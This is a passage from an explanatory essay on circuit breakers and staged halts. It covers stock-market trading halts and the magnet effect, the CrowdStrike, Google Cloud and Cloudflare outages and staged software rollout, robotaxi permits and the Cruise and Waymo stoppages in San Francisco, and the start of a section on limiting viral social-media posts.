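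The halts worked well on the whole. Share trading stopped on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But CME did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays. CME has since changed its restart rule so that futures reopen five minutes before shares, which gives buyers a price to go by.

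The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without harming it. Volatility, the size of price swings, fell after trading resumed. But the first minutes of trading are often the most volatile of the day, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so some of that fall would probably have happened without a halt.

The Working Group's own figures give little reason to think the market needed the midday halt on 18 March. In the last few minutes before it, the number of shares on offer at the best available prices was close to January's level for most groups of securities. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that he sees no obvious sign the market was failing as it neared the threshold in March 2020, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

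### The magnet effect

The threshold for a trading halt might itself affect share prices, because traders know where it is. If they hurry to sell before a halt locks them in, they push the price towards the threshold and make a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Electrical breakers don't have this problem, because the current in a wire does not depend on the breaker's threshold.

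Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a model to show how this could happen even if every trader is calm and rational. The cause in the model is the risk of holding shares that one cannot sell. In an invented example, an optimistic investor has $100, borrows another $100 and holds $200 of shares. While the market is open, she can limit her losses by selling some shares after each fall. During a halt she cannot, and if the shares reopen at half their price, she loses her entire $100. So before the halt begins, she sells the shares she bought with borrowed money.

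Other optimists do the same. The remaining buyers think less of the shares, so the price has to drop to what they will pay. Traders expect this, so the price weakens and swings more widely well before it reaches the threshold. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang report that this extra volatility is greater when pessimists own only a small part of the market. This is probably because optimists then set the price in normal times, and it has further to fall when pessimists start setting it.

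In the model, a halt hurts investors if most of them trade to spread their risks, because it stops them from doing so, but it can help them if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

To test the model, Chen and his co-authors used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. For each moment they calculated how far the market was from the nearest threshold. A market down 5 per cent, for example, was 2 percentage points from a halt. The results matched the model's predictions. As the distance shrank, trading increased, sharp moves were more often downward, and volatility rose, slowly at first and then faster.

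A market without a breaker might show a similar pattern, though, since large falls and high volatility tend to occur together. Data from near the threshold are also scarce. The Working Group counted only five days between the start of limit up-limit down and early 2021 on which the S&P 500 fell by at least 6 per cent, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. The futures evidence on the last percentage point before a halt therefore comes mostly from a few days of panic about the pandemic.

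The World Federation of Exchanges reached the opposite conclusion in *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study of the March 2020 halts. It found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell before trading stops. After the halt, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. It also found one drawback: firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share.

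The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, the claim that prices fall faster as they near a halt threshold. An SEC advisory subcommittee, citing China, had suggested in 2016 that the first threshold should return to 10 per cent, but the one person who sat on both bodies changed their mind after March 2020. The Working Group argued mainly that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 per cent. That does not quite answer the claim, which is about the fall before a halt. On three of the four days there was almost no approach to observe, and the index slid gradually towards 7 per cent only on 18 March, over about two hours. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 per cent and turned back before reaching 7 per cent.

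Both studies come from the industry. The Federation represents exchanges, which run the halts. The Working Group consisted of exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. Both groups had the best access to the data, but they were hardly neutral.

Independent research does not settle the matter either. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent results, partly because market-wide halts are so rare that most studies use limits on single shares or futures instead. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found that prices in China did accelerate towards the market-wide threshold. For a small group of shares that were rising towards their daily price ceiling while the market collapsed,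 the pull of the ceiling became, by one measure, six times as strong once the index was within 3 points of a halt.

The two sides could both be right about March 2020 if buyers withdrew and sellers did not rush to sell. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine circuit-breaker trips in six countries that month. Prices fell faster and faster as they approached the limit, but in most cases trading volume dropped. Prices can fall quickly on very few trades if buyers have withdrawn their orders. That would explain both the accelerating falls and the lack of a rush to sell, but not the increase in trading that Hui Chen's group found. However, that group studied falls of all sizes over seven years, while the Federation studied only the approach to four halts.

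The design of the halt probably also matters. Traders have little to fear from a 15-minute pause, but much more from a closure until the next day. China's threshold was tight, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the market for the day, and prices there already swung widely. The magnet effect could well be strong under those conditions but too weak to detect in the United States.

A convincing test of the magnet effect would use records of orders as well as trades, to show whether people rushed to sell or buyers withdrew. It would also need falls of the same size when no halt was possible. The American rule would allow this comparison, because the 7 per cent halt does not apply late in the afternoon. If the effect is real, prices should fall faster as losses approach 7 per cent at 2:30 p.m., but not at 3:30. Falls that deep have been too rare to make the comparison.

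Another approach is to compare disclosed price limits with secret ones. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, got the same results for both. This counts against the magnet effect, because traders cannot rush to trade before the price reaches a limit they do not know.

### South Korea's year of halts

No other major market has triggered its circuit breaker as often as South Korea's did in 2026. Trading there stops for 20 minutes when the main index, the Kospi, has been down at least 8 per cent for one minute. That had happened only six times before 2026, most recently in August 2024. The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters* reported the seventh halt on 4 March. By 6 November there had been ten halts that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), or 11, according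 to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026).

The Kospi more than doubled in under six months to a record close of 9,114.55 on 22 June, then lost almost half its value by late November. The chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make up more than half of the index, so it tends to move with investor sentiment about AI spending.

The 8 per cent threshold stayed the same while ordinary daily swings grew. Korea's volatility index stood at 89 on 23 June, according to Segye Ilbo's *삼전닉스發 ‘검은 화요일’… 코스피 역대급 폭락* (2026). Such an index gives the expected swing over a year, in per cent, and dividing it by 16 (roughly the square root of the number of trading days in a year) gives a typical daily move. At 89, a typical move is about 5.6 per cent, so an 8 per cent fall is less than one and a half times that. The comparable index in the United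 States averages around 20, which puts the 7 per cent threshold there at more than five typical moves. In March 2020 the US index rose above 80, and American trading halts began to be triggered too. Chen advises setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which a fixed percentage does only while volatility stays the same.

After trading halts in Korea, prices sometimes fell further and sometimes partly recovered. The Kospi closed down 12.06 per cent on 4 March and 9.99 per cent on 23 June, in both cases after falling further once trading resumed. International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reported that the 6 November halt came at 9:03 a.m., with the index down 8.52 per cent, and that the loss had shrunk to 6.02 per cent by the close. These mixed results would be expected if halts merely gave people time to think, but also if halts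 had no effect.

The S&P 500 fell about 6 per cent on 4 April 2025, after the announcement of new tariffs, but this was not enough to trigger a trading halt. Three days later, Japan's exchange paused trading in share-index futures. On 20 November 2026, in a sell-off of AI companies, the S&P 500 fell 3.7 per cent, about half the fall needed for a halt.

Korea also has a milder device, which traders call a sidecar. When futures on the Kospi's 200 largest companies have been down at least 5 per cent for a minute, the exchange suspends programme trading, the automated buying and selling of many shares at once, for five minutes. Other trading continues. By 23 June 2026, the exchange had used sidecars 27 times that year, against four full halts. It used one at 11:33 a.m. on 23 November, for the second trading day running, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar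 for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026) reported that the index fell by as much as 5.8 per cent that day but had recovered to 3.2 per cent down shortly before the close. Researchers need to compare days like that one, when the index came within a few percentage points of a full halt and then recovered, with days when it did not recover. Korea's halts in 2026 already outnumber all the market-wide halts in American history.

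## Software updates: the CrowdStrike outage and staged release

A stock exchange opens to every trader at once, so its circuit breakers can act only after prices have begun to fall. A software company can instead use a staged rollout, which sends an update to a small group of customers first. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers without a staged rollout, and about 8.5 million of them crashed.

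### The faulty file

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole machine. Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company also issued small settings files describing new attack patterns, several times a day according to its *Technical Details* (2024), and these did not go through the same stages.

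CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon began to monitor how programs pass messages to one another. The settings for this feature had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to check against them. In the tests, and in the first four updates that used the feature, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. The file of 19 July was the first to put a specific pattern there. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows. The program that checks such files before release had passed this one because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

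CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. It affected Windows machines that had a recent version of Falcon and were online during that time. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). Many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals and other organisations that cannot work without their computers.

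### Why withdrawing the file did not restore the machines

Falcon saves its settings files on the computer's disk, as CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains. It starts very early in the boot process to catch malicious software that does the same. A crashed machine therefore restarted, loaded Falcon, read the same bad file and crashed again, often before it could download the corrected one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes millions of devices caught in such loops.

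Withdrawal protected only the machines that had not yet received the file. On many of the others, someone had to start the computer in a mode that does not load Falcon and then delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines in contact with its servers was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level. That figure includes machines that never crashed, so it does not show how quickly the crashed ones recovered.

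CrowdStrike responded in 78 minutes, which is quick for a company that has to find a fault and agree on a remedy. But each machine crashed as soon as Falcon used the new file, so no realistic response could have saved the machines that already had it. The company could have limited the damage only by sending the file to fewer machines before checking the results.

### A staged rollout, step by step

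Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, has published a detailed account of how it releases software (Cloudflare, 2026). Its procedure is much the same as the one CrowdStrike planned after the outage.

1. Before the release, the team decides what to measure, how bad a result it will tolerate and what to do if the result is worse. For some services Cloudflare accepts more false alarms in return for catching smaller faults.
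2. A small group receives the update. Engineers call it a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Cloudflare starts with its own employees and then moves to customers who use its free service. Employees' machines may be too alike to reveal every fault, so a later group should be a random sample.
3. The team waits. The waiting time has to be at least as long as the fault takes to appear, which for CrowdStrike's file would have been minutes at most.
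4. The team compares the updated machines with unchanged ones over the same period. Suppose 60 of 10,000 updated machines crash in an hour, when 10 is normal. The update may be at fault, or it may be Monday morning and every machine may be busier than usual. If 58 of 10,000 unchanged machines crashed as well, the update is probably harmless. A crashed machine may be unable to report anything, so the comparison must count silence as a bad sign.
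5. If the updated machines do worse, a program returns them to the earlier version without waiting for a person to approve it.
6. If they do no worse, a larger group receives the update, perhaps 5 per cent of machines, then 25 per cent, then all of them, with another wait and another comparison each time.

If CrowdStrike had first released the file to 1 per cent of machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Those 85,000 would still have needed repair, because a rollback cannot reach a computer that will not start. The first stage could have been far smaller, because a fault that crashes nearly every machine shows up in a group of 100. A stage of 0.01 per cent would have reached about 850 machines. By the rule of three, a large first group is useful mainly for finding rare faults.

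Some teams add a stage before the canary, in which the new version runs alongside the old one on real inputs but controls nothing. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried this "shadow deployment" with new skills for simulated robot arms. Isolated tests missed 40 per cent of the faults in new versions, and these appeared only in the shadow stage. Installing every new version directly gave a slightly higher task success rate (72.9 per cent, against 67.4 with the staged process), but by the last of six rounds 60 per cent of activations were unsafe, compared with none under the staged process. When a version went wrong after activation, rollback worked about 80 per cent of the time. The figures come from one simulated workbench, so they are weak evidence about rates elsewhere, but they are a reason to practise rollbacks before relying on them.

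### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An automatic rollout checks its results again and again, so that it can stop a bad update early. This creates a statistical problem. Suppose a team sets its limit so that a single check of a harmless update has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The difference between the two groups drifts up and down by chance, and every check is another opportunity to catch it outside the limit. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent, and with 20 checks to about 25 per cent. (Ten unrelated checks would give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent, but each check here reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.)

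In one week of 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments of one of its systems. If all 50 were harmless, a false-alarm rate of 19 per cent would cause nine or ten needless rollbacks a week, and a rate of 5 per cent would cause two or three. Engineers who see ten false alarms a week will soon start overriding them, as the Therac-25's operators did.

Sequential tests allow repeated checking while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at a chosen level. The simplest method is to use a stricter limit at every check than a single check would need. With ten checks, the overall risk stays at 5 per cent if a harmless update has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit at each check. The preset limits in the RotaTeq vaccine trial served a similar purpose.

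Another kind of test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets a team check the results any number of times. In an invented example, 1 machine in 1,000 normally crashes in the hour after an update, and the team wants to catch an update that raises this to 1 in 100. The team keeps a score that starts at 1. A crash is ten times as likely with the bad update, so each crash multiplies the score by 0.01/0.001 = 10. Each machine that keeps running multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The team rolls the update back if the score ever reaches 20.

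If the update is harmless, the score neither rises nor falls on average, because

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999) = 1.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, since otherwise the average outcome would be more than the $1 stake. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often the team checks. Two crashes among the first 150 machines bring the score to about 26 and trigger a rollback, but two among the first 300 leave it at about 7. An update that crashes 1 machine in 100 usually triggers a rollback within a few hundred machines. This is slower than acting on the first suspicious result, but it causes fewer false alarms.

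### Google Cloud, June 2025

Staged release did not prevent an outage on 12 June 2025 at Google Cloud, which runs software and stores data for other companies. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from an affected customer, reproduces Google's report on the causes.

Before Google Cloud answers a request, a program called Service Control checks that the sender has permission and has not exceeded a quota. On 29 May Google added a new quota check and released the code region by region. The release caused no problems because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy called for it, and no policy did yet. Two weeks later a policy change with some blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

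The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a "red button". Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. But the code had no feature flag, a setting that turns on a new feature for a few users or regions at a time after the code is in place everywhere.

Google's conclusion that a feature flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers seems too confident. Only a policy with blank fields triggered the fault, so a cautious launch without such a policy would have gone as smoothly as the code release did. If Google had finished turning on the feature before 12 June, the crash would have been just as widespread. Google also promised to roll out policy data changes gradually, which addresses the fault more directly.

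Recovery was slow in the larger regions, taking up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one, because the copies of Service Control there restarted together and overloaded the database they all queried. The usual remedy is for each copy to wait a random time before it tries again, and to double the range of possible waits after every failure, for example up to 1 second, then 2, then 4. Service Control lacked this, so engineers had to slow the restarts manually. Restarts of large systems therefore need to be staged, as releases do.

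### Cloudflare, November 2025 to May 2026

Cloudflare released its software in stages, but it sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, visitors to many of the websites it serves saw error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file that helps its software distinguish people from bots. The company rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to all its machines. That day, a database change filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it past a limit of 200 entries. The software reading the file crashed instead of rejecting it.

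An automated test detected errors within three minutes, but Cloudflare's engineers took more than two hours to become confident of the cause. The database change was being rolled out gradually and had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad. This misled the engineers, because the network kept recovering and failing again, as it might under attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on other companies' machines, happened to fail at the same time. Cloudflare restored an old file at 14:30, three hours after the first errors. If the file had gone out in stages, a program could have rolled it back before anyone knew the cause, because only the machines with the new file would have failed.

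An off switch caused the next outage, on 5 December. Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a change to protect its customers against a newly published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool did not work with that change, so engineers turned the tool off with a "killswitch" that acted on every server within seconds. They had never used the killswitch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of its traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. This fits Perrow's warning that safety devices add new ways to fail. Using an off switch changes a running system, so it needs testing like any other change.

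Cloudflare then gave first priority to making system changes safer, and announced on 1 May 2026 that this work was complete. A new system called Snapstone now releases settings in stages, monitors the results and rolls back automatically if something goes wrong. If a machine receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the old one, or lets traffic through without the bot check if there is no old one. More than 200 staff practised emergency access to the company's tools. Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both outages. The mechanisms do match the faults, but the company is assessing its own repairs.

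The programme caused an outage of its own on 20 February. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up task meant to remove blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted on the network. Because of a bug, the task requested a list of all the blocks, including those customers still wanted, and began to delete them. It worked through the list one part at a time and had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. It took more than four further hours to restore them all. Cloudflare now plans what it calls a circuit breaker, which will halt changes that are too fast or too broad. The task withdrew an average of 22 blocks a minute, so a hypothetical limit of 50 blocks in total would have stopped it within three minutes.

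### What staging can and cannot catch

A staged rollout works best on faults like CrowdStrike's, which appear within the waiting time, change something the company measures and affect each machine separately. But even a crash can go undetected if nothing triggers it during the rollout, as happened with Google's quota check and with CrowdStrike's fault, which had gone unnoticed since February. Both companies had released the code in stages, and the trigger came later in a data file that went everywhere at once.

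Staged release misses harms that take longer to appear than the stages last. A hiring program that drives people out of a trade over 18 months would look harmless after an hour with 1 per cent of users and after a week with 25 per cent. A company can keep a small group of users on the old version for a year or more for comparison, but this helps only if the company measures the harm, which may fall on people who are not its users.

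Harms that appear only at scale, like the delivery robots' blockages, are also hard to detect in the first stage of a release. The overload during Google's recovery was one such harm. The smaller regions came back first, and their recovery would have shown no sign of the overload in the larger ones. Later stages reveal more, but they also expose more people.

### The cost of delay

Security companies have a serious reason to skip staged release. Machines remain exposed to a new attack until the update arrives, and attackers can study the first copies to learn which defenses the remaining machines lack. CrowdStrike's file of 19 July was meant to detect attack methods the company had recently seen in use. Cloudflare rebuilt its bot file every five minutes because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

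This is a better argument for short stages than for no stages. Faults that crash machines appear within minutes, so running CrowdStrike's file on a few hundred machines for ten minutes would have exposed the fault, and few attacks spread so fast that a ten-minute delay would change the outcome. When one does, the company can knowingly accept the risk of a shorter wait for that update. CrowdStrike now also lets customers choose when they receive new settings files. That suits a hospital that would rather wait, but if most customers wait for others to go first, the early stages will include too few kinds of machine to be a good test.

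After its two outages, Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needed to change its whole network within seconds. In December, it was already releasing the urgent protection against the React flaw gradually. The change that caused the outage turned off an internal testing tool, and it could have waited.

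## Robotaxis: permits by stages and fleet-wide stoppages

California permits robotaxis (self-driving taxis) in stages, much as a careful software company releases an update. But state agencies decide when each stage begins, and a stopped car stays in the road until it is moved.

### The permit ladder

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe. A company first tests them with a safety driver at the wheel, then without one, and then applies to deploy them commercially. To carry paying passengers it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Each company's permission covers an "operational design domain", meaning the roads and conditions in which its cars may drive.

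The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that a suspension has no set length. When the DMV suspends a company's driverless permits, the company also loses its CPUC authority to carry passengers without a driver. The CPUC can also suspend a company independently, and can keep that suspension in place after the DMV lifts its own. In 2023 San Francisco could not suspend a company's permits or its passenger authority, although the city's fire crews and bus drivers were often the first to encounter a stopped car.

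### Cruise in 2023

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to operate across San Francisco at all hours. Three days earlier it was still asking both companies how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, and why. The city had wanted the CPUC to set safety requirements before expanding the service in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023).

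The day after the vote, nearly a dozen Cruise cars stopped within two blocks and traffic backed up in every direction. The following week, a fire engine with its sirens on hit a Cruise car at a junction and injured the car's passenger. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed (Mission Local, 2023). The response was quick, but a smaller fleet only makes accidents less frequent, and the most important fault had not yet appeared.

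At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some.

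More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The agencies that could suspend the company found out much later.

| Who | Received or saw the full video |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments | 3 October, according to Cruise staff |
| Federal road-safety regulator | 3 October, according to Cruise staff |
| DMV | 13 October |
| CPUC | 19 October |

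According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed it on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which concluded that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video at their meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in three of those meetings. The firm could not establish which video the DMV saw, and it interviewed no regulators.

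Cruise employees said that the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had declined an offer to see the video. In a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023), the analyst who took Cruise's call said that nobody had offered to show it. Even if Cruise's version is right, its staff knew the most important fact about the accident and waited for officials to notice it in the video. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors were paying, called this a "passive, nontransparent approach", according to Fortune (2024).

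The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. It waited 11 days for the full video and took another 11 to act on it, so withheld information explains about half of the delay. Cruise could have stopped its cars on 3 October, but it grounded its driverless fleet nationwide only after the suspension (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). A federal recall and large job cuts followed.

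A breaker that relies on a company to report its own accidents gives that company a reason to keep quiet. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)'s *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) cited penalties of up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counting separately. The maximum penalty would be $1.5 million for a single offence lasting 15 days, the time Cruise took to give the CPUC a full account. Fines of that size are unlikely to outweigh the fear of losing a permit, unless the company expects officials to find out anyway.

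### Waymo in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when its software is uncertain, a car may request confirmation from a remote employee that it can go, and it stays stopped until someone answers.

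Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that it detected dark signals from noon but had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

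The city's transport agency gave a harsher account on behalf of the emergency services. Its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the Saturday before. The true number was probably higher, because staff were too busy to record every incident. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and one public transport vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

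The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not free the cars already waiting at junctions, and others still had to park or drive back to a depot through the same dark streets. In the timing condition, *S* is the time until the harm stops, which here was at least two hours longer than announcing a halt took.

There had been a warning during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The mayor sent texts again in December. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) puts the first of these messages, about a car blocking a fire engine, at 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension.

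### How a question becomes a queue

A request for confirmation is harmless when only one car sends it, because an employee is nearly always free to answer. A small staff can serve a large fleet on an ordinary day because cars send these requests at unrelated times, but a blackout causes many cars to send them at once.

In an invented example, a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, about 13 arrive each minute and no car waits. As a power cut spreads, the cars meet more dark traffic lights and send requests more often.

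Let *N* be the number of cars, *C* the number of requests the staff can answer per minute, and *T* the number of minutes a car drives between one answer and its next request. Once the staff are busy all the time, they get round to each car every *N*/*C* minutes, here 800/40 = 20. The car spends *T* of those minutes driving and the rest standing still, so the wait is

*W* = *N*/*C* − *T*.

| A car drives this long before asking | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
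|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 seconds | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 13 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 600 |

The first doubling of requests is hardly noticeable, but the second increases the wait tenfold and leaves a quarter of the fleet stopped in the road. A company can therefore detect the problem earlier by counting requests than by watching waiting times. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals.

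The formula also suggests a circuit breaker for the whole fleet. If each car sends a request every 15 minutes, the staff can keep up with fewer than 600 cars (40 × 15). The company could park 300 cars early and keep the other 500 running with almost no queue. If it waited until each car sent a request every 5 minutes, it would have to park more than 600.

Real staffing is similar to the example's. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Nobody outside the industry can work out how long cars actually wait for help, because none of the seven companies that answered an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey plans a law that would cover both reporting and the connection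 delay between car and assistant. Reporting matters more for this problem, because Waymo's typical connection delay is a quarter of a second or less, whereas in December its cars were waiting for a free assistant.

Waiting cars also add to the queue, because a car stopped at a junction blocks the cars behind it, some of which may be robotaxis too. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. That is hard to do if the system handles every car as a separate case.

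### When stopping does harm

A self-driving car has no equivalent to switching off the Therac-25's beam, which always made the patient safer. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and request help when they can't handle a situation. This protects the passengers and, on a quiet street, barely inconveniences other people. But stopping in front of an ambulance can do more harm than trying to drive on cautiously.

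The Cruise car made the opposite mistake from the Waymo cars, too many of which waited for permission to move. It had already stopped, and it hurt the pedestrian by trying to clear the road after failing to establish whether anyone might be underneath or close by. So neither "stay still" nor "pull over" is safe as a fixed rule. The car has to make that check first, and if nobody is there, it should be able to reach the kerb without asking a person.

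Waymo now marks areas that have lost power, so its cars send fewer requests to remote staff there and cross junctions more decisively. This addresses the cause of the queue of requests, but it also removes some human checks at junctions where the lights have failed, and any error in the cars' judgement would repeat across the fleet. It is unclear how much protection those checks gave, since remote staff also make mistakes. The companies claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Markey points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this.

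### The cost of a pause

If robotaxis crash less than human drivers, keeping them off the road also leads to injuries. Waymo says it has improved road safety over more than 100 million driverless miles, but its account of the blackout gives no crash rates. Hypothetical crash rates can still illustrate how the harm from a pause depends on its length.

Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have one every two million miles. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week. Over that distance, human drivers would have 12 such crashes and Waymo's cars would have two. Grounding the whole fleet for a week would then cause about ten extra injury crashes, if people made all the same trips with human drivers. Halting 829 cars for six hours would cause about 0.1 extra injury crashes. On these figures, suspending Waymo's San Francisco service an hour or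 two earlier would have reduced safety only slightly.

A long suspension is harder to justify if the cars are that much safer. But a good record at Waymo would not be evidence that Cruise's cars are safe. Crash rates also don't count delays to ambulances, and they are averages over millions of mostly ordinary miles, so one evening of failures barely changes them.

### The rules of 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes several that address the failures in San Francisco. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Companies must report when their cars become immobilised. The DMV can also limit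 fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions without a company's consent, which it relied on with Cruise in August 2023.

The permit stages are a weaker safeguard than they appear. A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy ordinary cars. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. If a company drives that distance without an injury crash, the rule of three implies only that its rate is probably below 60 injury crashes per million miles, which is 20 times the rate assumed above for human drivers. The DMV also requires a structured safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, but the value of this check depends heavily on how critically DMV staff read it.

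A company could meet the 30-second rule every day for a year and still fail in an earthquake, which would overwhelm its remote staff and its hotline at the same time. San Francisco had asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Such an exercise could deliberately recreate December's queue by having several hundred parked cars send help requests at once.

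## Social media: limits on fast-spreading content

A social media platform can pause a single post while the rest of the service keeps running. Pausing a post also doesn't create a physical obstruction, as stopping a robotaxi can. In 2020 several American writers proposed "virality circuit breakers". If a post spread unusually fast, these would hold it back until someone had reviewed it.

The idea gained support during the pandemic. In May 2020 *Plandemic*, a video claiming that masks are dangerous, got more than 8 million views in a week before YouTube, Facebook and Twitter removed it. In July a video promoting the drug hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19 reached 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours. The platforms had rules against such videos but applied them too late.

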